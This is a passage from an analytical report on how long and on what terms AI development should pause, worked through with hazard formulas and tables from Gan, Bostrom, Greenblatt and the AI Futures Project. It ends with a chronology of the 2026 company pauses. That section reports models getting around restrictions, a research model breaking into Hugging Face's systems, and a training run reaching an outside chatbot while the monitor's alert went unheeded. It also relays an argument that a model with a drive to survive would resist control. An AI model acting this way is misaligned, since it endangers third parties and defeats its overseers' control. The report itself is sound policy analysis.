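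### How high *w* would have to be

If *w* is constant, the formula implies that a proposed pause of δ months is worse than no pause when *w* is above *A*(1 − e^(−*m*δ))/δ. The pause is too long when *w* is above *mA*e^(−*m*δ), because the final month then adds more danger than it removes.

The table uses two sets of invented inputs. In the first, *A* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.05, as in the earlier illustration. The second is closer to MIRI's outlook, with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause (*A* = 2.3) and slow research (*m* = 0.01). The 20-year halt is also an example, since the draft sets no end date. All limits are percentages per month.

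| Pause | Worse than none (*A* = 0.5, *m* = 0.05) | Too long (*A* = 0.5, *m* = 0.05) | Worse than none (*A* = 2.3, *m* = 0.01) | Too long (*A* = 2.3, *m* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 1 year | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Amodei, 2 years | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Plan A, 5 years | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Plan A, 10 years | 0.42 | 0.006 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| MIRI's halt, 20 years | 0.21 | Almost 0 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

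Amodei's request does some good over the widest range of values, including a *w* of 1 percent a month, which would make Plan A harmful with the first set of inputs. The rows for Amodei overstate the benefit, though, because they treat his slowdown as a complete pause at today's capabilities.

The case for a halt of decades depends on slow research as well as a large *A*. When *m* is 0.05, researchers remove 95 percent of the later danger in five years, so another fifteen years would add little. When *m* is 0.01, they remove only 45 percent in five years. At that pace, with *A* at 2.3 and *w* at 0.1 percent, a two-year pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 90 to 84 percent, a five-year pause to 73 percent, and a twenty-year halt to 36 percent. Someone who expects alignment to be that hard can reasonably regard a year or two as far too short.

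This creates a difficulty for Plan A. If billions of expert-level models make safety research very fast, the same formula gives a shorter optimal hold. With *m* at 0.2, *A* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.1 percent, the optimum is about 23 months. The governments could end the hold early if the research went that well, and keep the full five years in reserve in case it did not.

An estimate of the total risk under Plan A gives a rough ceiling for *w*. An illustrative total of 15 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.163, so even if all of it fell within a five-year hold, *w* would average only 0.27 percent a month. At that rate, with the first set of inputs, Plan A would be better than no pause, but the best length would be about 45 months rather than the full five years.

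The constant-*w* formula probably understates the case for a pause under Plan A, because the plan keeps models in monitored data centres where companies can retrain them as safety research improves. If research protected those models as well as it protects future ones, Gan's rule would apply, and with the first set of inputs *w* would have to exceed 2.5 percent a month to outweigh the benefit of a pause of any length. That higher limit applies less well to MIRI's halt, which leaves open-weight models on machines that no developer can update.

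## The case against lingering near human level

Opponents of a long pause see waiting as a main source of danger, whereas advocates assume it has few downsides. The opponents argue that people who have just learned to build a dangerous technology should not stay at that stage any longer than they have to.

### Why survival needs safer technology ahead

The most general form of this argument comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their economic model covers technology as a whole, with calls to pause AI as one example of the thinking they question. The simplest version has five steps:

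1. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and it is never exactly zero.
2. If that chance stays above some fixed level forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.
3. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if the hazard rate falls toward zero, and does so fast enough to keep the total finite.
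4. Because the hazard depends only on technology, it can fall that far only if more advanced technology is safer.
5. Faster progress reaches the safer technology sooner and shortens the time at every dangerous level on the way. If no safer technology exists, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does not make it more likely.

In symbols, let *L* be the level of technology, *h*(*L*) the hazard rate at that level and *v*(*L*) the speed of progress there. The time spent crossing a small range d*L* is d*L*/*v*, so the cumulative hazard is

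*H* = ∫ [*h*(*L*)/*v*(*L*)] d*L*

Speed appears only in the denominator, so raising it can only lower the total.

Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, the next stage carries 2 percent, and everything after that is safe. Spending ten years at each stage gives a cumulative hazard of 0.3, or a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. Spending five years at each halves the hazard and lowers the chance to 14 percent. People on the faster path would see the yearly danger double after five years instead of ten, and might wrongly conclude that speed was making the world less safe. Stopping permanently at the first stage avoids the second, but the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 percent after a century and keeps rising.

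Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining that a disaster returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back often enough, one of the repeats would end in catastrophe.

The size of the effect depends on how dangerous the present is. In one simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, and skipping ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe over those ten years would be 70 percent. This is therefore a strong argument against a pause of a year or two only if the background hazard *w* is already high.

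The five steps don't show that safer technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect it, based on safety being a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate can then rise and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In their model, this makes survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough as people get richer. They think economic evidence supports this condition.

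### When the next step is more dangerous than waiting

The simple model has no safety learning rate, *m*, so the world becomes safer only as technology advances, not as time passes. However, advocates of a pause believe that alignment researchers can make progress while capabilities stand still.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this can reverse their result. In their counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + *t*)², which shrinks over time however fast technology advances. If the level of technology is the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it is (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Their favourable result applies when every technology speeds up equally, including those that provide safety. An AI pause is much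 narrower, since it holds back AI capabilities and lets vaccine research, computer security and alignment research continue.

The result also changes when danger comes from taking steps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), which turns the cumulative hazard into

*H* = ∫ *h*(*L*) × *v*(*L*)^(ζ − 1) d*L*

If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, as in the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, and delay doesn't change the total risk unless people stop permanently. If ζ is above 1, moving faster makes each step more dangerous, so slower progress is safer. This fits Amodei's view that the risk depends on how carefully companies develop their models. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is still safer.

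If all the danger comes from steps forward, a permanent halt is safest because people never take the dangerous ones. Good policy widens the range of ζ in which faster progress reduces risk, but this depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments balance safety against consumption optimally, and they accept that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusion.

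Comparing *mA* with *w* shows how much must be learned during a pause near human level to defeat the argument against it. If *w* is 0.1 percent a month and *A* is 1.39, the AI Futures Project's figure, research has to remove only 0.07 percent of the later hazard each month, or less than 1 percent a year. If *w* is 1 percent a month and *A* is 0.05, it has to remove 20 percent a month. The case against lingering is therefore weak for people who think the next step is much more dangerous than the present. The distant future matters little to this comparison, because even someone who is sure that safety lies ahead can want to prepare better for the step that leads there.

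### Gan's case in which slowing always adds risk

Safety research doesn't always make a slowdown worthwhile, even when it works. Gan describes a special case with three conditions:

- The state hazard is the same at every level of capability.
- There is no step hazard, so training a stronger model is not dangerous in itself.
- Safety knowledge grows at a constant rate over time, regardless of how capable the models are.

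Under these conditions, one more month of delay always increases the cumulative hazard, by *h*e^(−*S*), where *h* is the constant state hazard before any safety research and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge when the takeoff period ends.

In Gan's model, no amount of slowing helps, because a slow lab and a fast lab are equally safe on any given date. In month 10, for example, both know the same amount about safety, and their AI models are equally dangerous even though the fast lab's are more capable. The danger ends when a lab finishes development, which the fast lab does in month 18, so the slow lab is exposed for longer. With *h* at 1 percent a month and Gan's usual learning rate, finishing in 18 months carries a catastrophe risk of about 8.7 percent. Stretching the same development over 30 months raises the risk to about 10.2 percent. The increase is small because researchers have removed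 most of the danger by month 18.

In this special case, the researchers make steady progress, but no future models will be more dangerous, so the slow lab has nothing worse to prepare for. This fits the view that today's models are already about as dangerous as AI will get, perhaps because criminals can misuse them and better AI would soon provide a defence.

In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, danger rises with capability, so a slower lab knows more by the time it reaches the most dangerous levels. If the lab spends half its computing power on capabilities research, a slight slowdown lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 per month of delay. Choosing between the two sets of assumptions requires knowing whether danger rises with capability faster than defences do.

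### Bostrom and the people who die while waiting

Bostrom also counts the deaths that would occur during a delay, which the calculations so far leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a well-aligned superintelligence might cure. He asks what timing would be best for people alive today, setting aside the interests of future generations.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

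The timing model lets people wait for safety research. Let μ₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and μ₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that maximizes expected life-years is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(μ₀ + *r*)/(μ₀ − μ₁)]

and people should launch immediately if this is negative. Some of the results in Bostrom's paper are:

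| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5 percent | Starting risk 20 percent | Starting risk 50 percent | Starting risk 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

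The longest waits in the table come from a high starting risk and fairly slow research. The wait is shorter if research is fast, because the work is soon done, or if it is very slow, because too many people would die before it helped. The longest waits are long by the AI industry's standards. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a 10 percent yearly reduction, the wait is nearly as long as the ten-year delay in Plan A, but the formula implies launching while the risk of killing everyone is still about 19 percent.

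The wait also depends on how life is valued. In the same example, discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years.

### Separating ordinary deaths from the background hazard

Ordinary deaths are a terrible loss, but they do not belong in *w* because humanity survives them. Someone can reject Bostrom's focus on existing people and still think that models near human level are too dangerous to keep for long. Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), is closer to the hazard argument because it weighs accumulating background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence.

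A death rate of 2.5 percent a year is about 0.21 percent a month. Caring about existing people's lifespans therefore has nearly the same effect in the timing formula as adding 0.21 percentage points to *w*. Whether this matters depends on how large *w* already is.

The next table is an original calculation with a starting risk of 50 percent and a 10 percent yearly reduction. It assumes that *w* stays constant until the launch and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. The middle column shows results when the goal is to maximize the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and the last column when the goal is to maximize the expected life-years of people alive today.

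| Background hazard *w* | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for existing people's life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent a month | 36 years | 9 years |
| 0.1 percent a month | 15 years | 6.4 years |
| 1 percent a month | No wait | No wait |

When *w* is very low, the case for speed rests almost entirely on counting ordinary deaths, so a critic who cares mainly about future generations can reject most of it on moral grounds. When *w* is 1 percent a month, waiting is a mistake whether or not ordinary deaths are counted, because research at this pace is too slow to offset the risk of waiting. If research were fast enough, waiting would no longer be a mistake.

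Bostrom has said that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as the correct moral view, but only as part of a more plausible one. He also wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch of superintelligence than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait for the risk to fall. If ordinary medicine cut deaths from ageing, existing people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom accepts that a firm prospect of such progress could justify postponing superintelligence for decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

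### A short pause late in development

Bostrom's more detailed model allows the pace of safety research to vary and divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, developers are still working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 begins once developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work.

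Bostrom expects learning to be fastest at the start of Phase 2, with very rapid progress for weeks to months and fast progress for about another year. Over the next several years the pace drops to about that of Phase 1, and after that progress is very slow. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under these assumptions, the best pause after AGI arrives often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is also better to speed up Phase 1, so that the productive period starts sooner.

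The danger from near-human-level models is a reason for a shorter pause. Bostrom says new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and wars over AI might raise death rates at that stage. When he doubles the yearly death rate in Phase 2 from 2.5 to 5 percent, the best pauses become somewhat shorter. That increase equals a *w* of about 0.2 percent a month, and he expects a larger increase to have a larger effect.

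He also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous its system is. At the start of Phase 2 the risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, and the developer runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail the test. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, so nobody can set the right length of the pause in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

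Pausing late makes sense only if learning improves faster than the danger grows. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the danger eventually grows faster, so a pause near the end is not worthwhile at the usual level of safety research. A Phase 2 system would also be a prime target for thieves. If the burst of learning turned out to be small, a developer that had hurried through Phase 1 would have a more dangerous model and little extra knowledge.

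Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI without an exact definition, so it is unclear when Phase 2 begins. Two people who accept his whole argument can disagree about whether, given the models of late 2026, developers should speed up or begin the pause.

### Whether bans decay

The calculations above assume that a pause holds. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* gives reasons to doubt this. It records a casual online chat from August 2026 between a supporter of pausing and antra, a main contributor at Anima Labs. The supporter came away more wary of a pause, though the two cited little evidence.

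Antra argues mainly that cheating on an AI ban is unusually profitable. A weapon of mass destruction has little everyday use, and a state must let others know it has one to gain influence from it, whereas the owner of a powerful AI model can profit from it in secret. Antra therefore expects people to break any ban on training new models within three or four years. A ban might also encourage talented researchers to look for cheaper training methods, since many now stay out of the field because they think they can't catch the leading companies.

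Secret projects would make waiting more dangerous and less useful. For example, if there is a 2 percent chance each month during a ban that a secret project builds a stronger model, and half of such models would cause an irreversible catastrophe, secret projects add 1 percentage point a month to the danger of waiting. Research done during the ban would also be worth less because, as antra points out, the people breaking the ban would have to find the new safety methods cheap and convincing enough to use.

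Commenters on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* replied that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. Antra answered that research on better model designs needs far less power, perhaps many megawatts, and billions of dollars, which a determined group could conceal. Another reply was that companies already have every reason to look for cheaper methods, so a ban on large training runs would not suddenly make the search more rewarding.

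The three-to-four-year limit is a guess, and Alexander's estimate for a secret project under Plan A is much longer. If antra is right, Amodei's extra year or two is still feasible, but a halt of several decades is not. Poor enforcement is a weaker objection to a short pause than to a long one, because cheaters have less time to catch up.

Antra also thinks politics would make a ban almost impossible to lift officially. Bostrom similarly worries that people may postpone a frightening decision each time it comes due. The two predictions are compatible, since a ban could stay in law long after people had stopped obeying it. That would be a particularly bad outcome, because the ban would hold back careful developers while careless ones kept working.

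Finally, antra argues that a ban would push AI systems into an adversarial relationship with people. If humans make clear that they intend to keep AI under control indefinitely, a system that wants to survive has a reason to resist them, and the resulting distrust might defeat alignment methods that would otherwise have worked. The supporter of pausing replied that a pause need not be hostile, because existing models would keep running and may have as much to fear from a misaligned successor as people do.

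The objection applies more to strict control of existing models than to a halt in training, and companies may want such control whether or not they pause. It also depends on models having a lasting drive to survive, which antra asserts without giving experimental evidence. If models do have one, restricting them heavily for years could raise *w*, and a long pause would need some way to limit the increase.

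## The case that the pause's terms matter more than its length

Two pauses of the same length can have very different results, depending on how capable the models are at the start and what the company does during the pause. In Gan's scenario, for example, moving computing power from capabilities research to safety during a one-year pause lowers the risk slightly more than adding a second year at the usual level of safety research.

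### What political will can buy

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that differ in who is willing to slow down for safety.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
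| D | A small team inside the company | Some of its computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI takes over range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. The EA Forum essay *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and likens that plan to today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

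Going from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and going from D to A lowers it by another 38. By these figures, having a few people with some computing power reduces the risk nearly as much as then adding a strong international agreement and ten years. However, the estimates are tentative. Time, resources and rules also all improve from one plan to the next, so it's unclear how much of the 38 points comes from the extra time alone.

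Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company leaders and staff make the main decisions. The leader of a Plan C company has only a few months to spend and has to choose carefully when to spend them.

### Pausing when AI can take over safety research

*AI 2040* has a supplement about this choice, an alignment roadmap that its two authors call a very rough draft. They assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders will accept a delay of several months. Even then, they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, so the roadmap is advice for making the best of a bad position.

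By default, the company would keep improving its models until they are just capable enough to take over AI research and ongoing safety work. This level is called Min-H, short for minimum handoff. Min-H is defined only by ability, so a model at this level may still be misaligned. The company would then pause general capability gains and use most of its lead to make the models trustworthy enough for a handoff. It would save some of the lead so the AI systems could also work carefully after the handoff.

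The reason for waiting to pause is that a company can use its lead only once, and stronger models get more safety research done per month. One of the roadmap's authors estimates the speedup of safety research by raising the speedup of AI research to the power 0.6. If models make AI research 3 times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and a six-month pause would produce as much safety research as about 12 months without AI help. If they make AI research 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5 times as fast, and the same pause would produce about 30 months' worth.

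Pausing later means that the company first has to pass through more dangerous levels. The proposal is to accept some risk of losing control during that stretch, on the view that this minimizes the total risk. A calculation original to this report shows how much risk this could justify. Suppose that research without AI help removes 5 percent of the later hazard per month, and ignore the danger during the pause itself. With AI help, six months at the lower level then removes 44 percent of all the hazard ahead. Six months at the higher level removes 78 percent, but only of the hazard that comes after that level. The later pause is better if less than about 44 percent of the hazard ahead falls between the two levels.

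People who expect most of the danger to come from models beyond Min-H should therefore agree with the roadmap, but those who think a company could easily lose control on the way there should want to stop sooner.

The plan also depends on the company noticing when it has reached Min-H, which could be hard. One author's 80 percent interval for how much AI would speed up AI research at that level is 5 to 100 times. The paper expects companies to overshoot in practice, and to hand over control gradually as people fall behind, without ever deciding to do so.

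Even at the right level, a pause of a few months may also be too short. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2040*, report his view that alignment is probably solvable but not in three months. The scenario's Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. So length still matters to people who favour a late pause. In the roadmap, the company should wait longer if its models seem to be deceiving it and less time if rivals are catching up.

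### When to pause earlier

The roadmap gives three situations in which a company should slow down before Min-H:

- It cannot keep its models under control all the way to that level.
- Its lead is so large that it can pause early and still have enough time later. The authors consider this unlikely under Plan C.
- Its security is bad, and rivals advance mainly by using what leaks.

In the third situation, the roadmap claims that slowing down early has almost no downside, because Chinese companies that depend on leaked American models and algorithms will slow down too if there is less to take. American companies would also have to coordinate, since otherwise one of them could overtake the company that slowed down. The roadmap suggests that American companies could develop only as fast as China would on its own, then use their lead to pause once they reach Min-H.

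The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It would take longer because Chinese companies learn from American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American ones. If China on its own needs 12 months to make 6 months' worth of progress, it moves at half the American pace. American companies could then also work at half speed without their lead shrinking.

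This is a rough calculation from uncertain estimates, and a company can slow down without giving up any lead only while the leaks continue. If it fixed its security and kept going at full speed, it would pull further ahead, so slowing down would mean giving up that extra lead. But good security takes time to build. The project points out that a company that races ahead with bad security may leak a superhuman model to its rivals almost at once, while one that slows down and improves its security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

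### When another month stops helping

Gan applies the rule *mA* − *w* at each date of his 18-month takeoff. As *w* rises and *A* shrinks, another month eventually does more harm than good.

| Computing power during the pause | Hazard removed by a month at the start | When another month stops helping | Capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 | 47 percent |
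| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | 59 percent |
| The capabilities share moves to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 | 70 percent |

The last column shows how much of the distance from full automation of software engineering to AI that dominates top experts has been covered. That column and the 0.057 come from applying Gan's equations to his inputs. How the company uses its computing power changes the value of an early month more than fourfold, but it moves the last useful date by less than two months. That shift still matters, because capability rises so fast by then that those two months cover almost a quarter of the range.

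These results assume the lab resumes at its old pace. If it instead catches up afterwards, a twelve-month pause in which nobody learns anything still helps, provided it begins before month 12.8.

Gan then looks for the best time to start a twelve-month pause in which the capabilities share moves to safety. He varies two assumptions that could favour the roadmap's late pause. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from early models might lose value as capability rises.

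| Safety yield by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Probability cut by starting at once | Probability cut by starting at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

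The safety yield is the learning rate *m* at the usual level of safety research. Waiting makes a real difference only when the yield triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, and even then it lowers the remaining risk from 30 to 27 percent. A higher yield alone is not enough, because early knowledge that keeps its value reduces risk throughout the later path.

Month 9.2 is also earlier than it sounds, because according to Gan's equations the lab has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range by then. The yield doubles from its starting value in about month 16, when more than a third of the danger has already passed.

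A defender of the roadmap could reply that Gan's tripling is too small or comes too late. Under the roadmap's 0.6 rule, safety research triples in speed when the speedup in AI research rises from 15 times to about 94 times, which a very capable model might achieve. If that happened while models were still fairly safe, the best time to start the pause would be later. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI becomes more useful for safety research before it becomes more dangerous, and nobody has measured either.

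### Four ways to slow a company down

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project lists four options for the US government:

1. **A temporary pause on improving frontier models**, including internal ones. For example, companies could have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The project sees this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Companies could still generate training data beforehand, and their staff could find ways to run existing models more cheaply.
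2. **Minimum shares of computing power**, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish almost all the results and code. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would be paying to help its competitors.
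3. **A delay before companies use new models for AI research**, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Its effect is largest if AI would otherwise speed up its own development very quickly.
4. **A cap on risk**, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

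The project would start with the simplest option and work towards the cap, using either the second or third option on the way. It thinks a well-run cap would be best because it rewards companies for lowering the danger, not just for moving slowly. A company could meet the cap by using a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

Gan compares versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. He tunes them to use about a year of lead, which requires a 21-month delay on research models instead of a nine-month one. The minimum shares lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves the capabilities share to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The cap's effect ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the delay's effect ranges from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

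The last two rules can increase the danger because they slow development mostly late in takeoff, when keeping existing models is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project considers this timing an advantage, because AI can then help more with alignment and the risk of going too fast is higher. Its view fits Gan's cases where safety research becomes more productive as AI capability grows, or where danger continues after takeoff. In his other cases, minimum shares or an early pause are safer.

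Waiting also carries a political risk. The project warns that a government planning to act once software engineering is fully automated might change its mind, or might not agree that this has happened until more dangerous milestones have passed. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive measures would already be worthwhile, but they all support trying moderate ones now.

### Who could measure a monthly risk

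A risk cap, unlike a halt on training, also applies to models a company already has. If the risk from those models alone exceeds the cap, stopping development isn't enough to comply. The company would have to restrict or withdraw the models, or make them safer.

The assessors would need the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, including the chance that the next model is more capable than expected, and the government would take a weighted average. Averaging could decide the result. If three equally weighted assessors estimated 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent, the average would be 1.2 percent and the company would fail, although two of the three thought the risk was well below the limit.

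Nobody could settle such a disagreement by waiting for outcomes, because correcting the estimates after the first irreversible catastrophe would be too late. The AI Futures Project accepts that the estimates would be subjective, expects companies to press assessors for low ones, and warns that a government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are easier to check and harder to abuse in this way.

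The assessments would also have to be fast. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the monthly hazard rises about 24-fold during the last five months, doubling roughly once a month. An estimate that was accurate one month could be half the true figure the next.

A monthly cap also permits a large total risk. The 1 percent figure comes from spreading a total risk of about 40 percent over three companies. If all three stayed at 1 percent a month for 30 months, the length of Gan's takeoff with a year's delay, the probability of catastrophe would be 59 percent. Gan's own cap is looser, at 4.92 percent a month for the three companies together. Over 30 months it only keeps the probability below about 77 percent, which is no better than the 75 percent he assumes at full speed. The actual risk could be much lower, because companies would spend many months well below the limit.

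Under a cap, the length of the slowdown depends on how well safety research goes. To meet Gan's cap, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the cap delays development by a year. At half that productivity, the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52 months. A government can't promise both this cap and a delay of at most a year unless it is confident that safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

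### Why a later pause cannot repair a breach

Gan gives three tests for whether a pause keeps a company within a monthly cap:

- The hazard must not have exceeded the cap before the pause.
- The current model must be safe enough to keep during the pause.
- The pause must be long enough to make the resumed development safe, but no longer than the available lead.

A company that fails the first test cannot pass it by pausing later, because people have already been exposed to the excess danger and research protects them only from then on. In Gan's scenario, the three companies exceed the combined cap from month 13.1 if they proceed at full speed.

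Starting early doesn't always satisfy the cap either. When the safety yield triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, a twelve-month pause under a combined cap of 15 percent a month works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, researchers learn too little that remains useful for the final models, and after that the hazard has already exceeded the cap. With a cap of 4.92 percent, no start date works. Even a pause that began immediately would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times the available lead.

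Keeping within the cap and minimizing the total risk are different goals. In the 15 percent example, the best permitted start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points. Starting in month 9.2 would cut it by 47.9 points but breach the cap later. In Gan's main scenario, starting a pause still lowers the total risk for almost three months after the companies first exceed the 4.92 percent cap, so a regulator who discovers a breach in that period should still order a pause.

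## What companies kept running during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily paused part of their work in 2026, and each chose what to stop. The pauses were too short to test the case for waiting months or years, but they are good evidence of what a company keeps running just after it finds its models hard to contain.

The table relies on the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

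| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Staff access to one unreleased model | Use of other models | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, from July | Code execution and internet tools for frontier models in research clusters | Work that OpenAI had cleared under new controls | Varied; much Astra work was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks |
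| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs, evaluations and preparations to release Astra | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July–August | Outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal cyber evaluations, after a brief halt | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic, July–August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Internal use of agents | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
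| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences, as a test | 11 days, until 1 October |

### A model withdrawn from staff

The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff can work on a problem for days without help. A limited group of employees had been using it when it began to get around restrictions in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the fixes. Researchers trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, turned the observed failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When they re-ran some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the forbidden actions, and OpenAI judged those still missed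 to be minor.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after employees had regained access to the model, so outsiders learned of the pause only after it was over. They still can't tell how long it lasted, because the account didn't say when it began or ended.

### Research during the August pause

After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. Safety and alignment research moved to the newly secured systems first.

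OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning applied to its latest models "intended for deployment". But the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If OpenAI followed that wording, the training halt did not cover research models like this one, though the limits on running code probably did.

OpenAI's staff kept working on products for customers during the training pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The technology site tbreak noted that the company was still serving GPT-5.2 in the United Arab Emirates. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described a pause in "some portions" of the work on Astra, which OpenAI still intended to release. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI announced that Astra would be available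 soon. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever staff used Astra with tools, so apparently they could also keep using it that way. Before the summer, its monitoring had not covered every use of a model with tools. The new system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If it raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

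The rule did not work as intended in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard, the run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and no one did until about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

### How the September halt ended

That incident led to the broadest of the pauses. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and after further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

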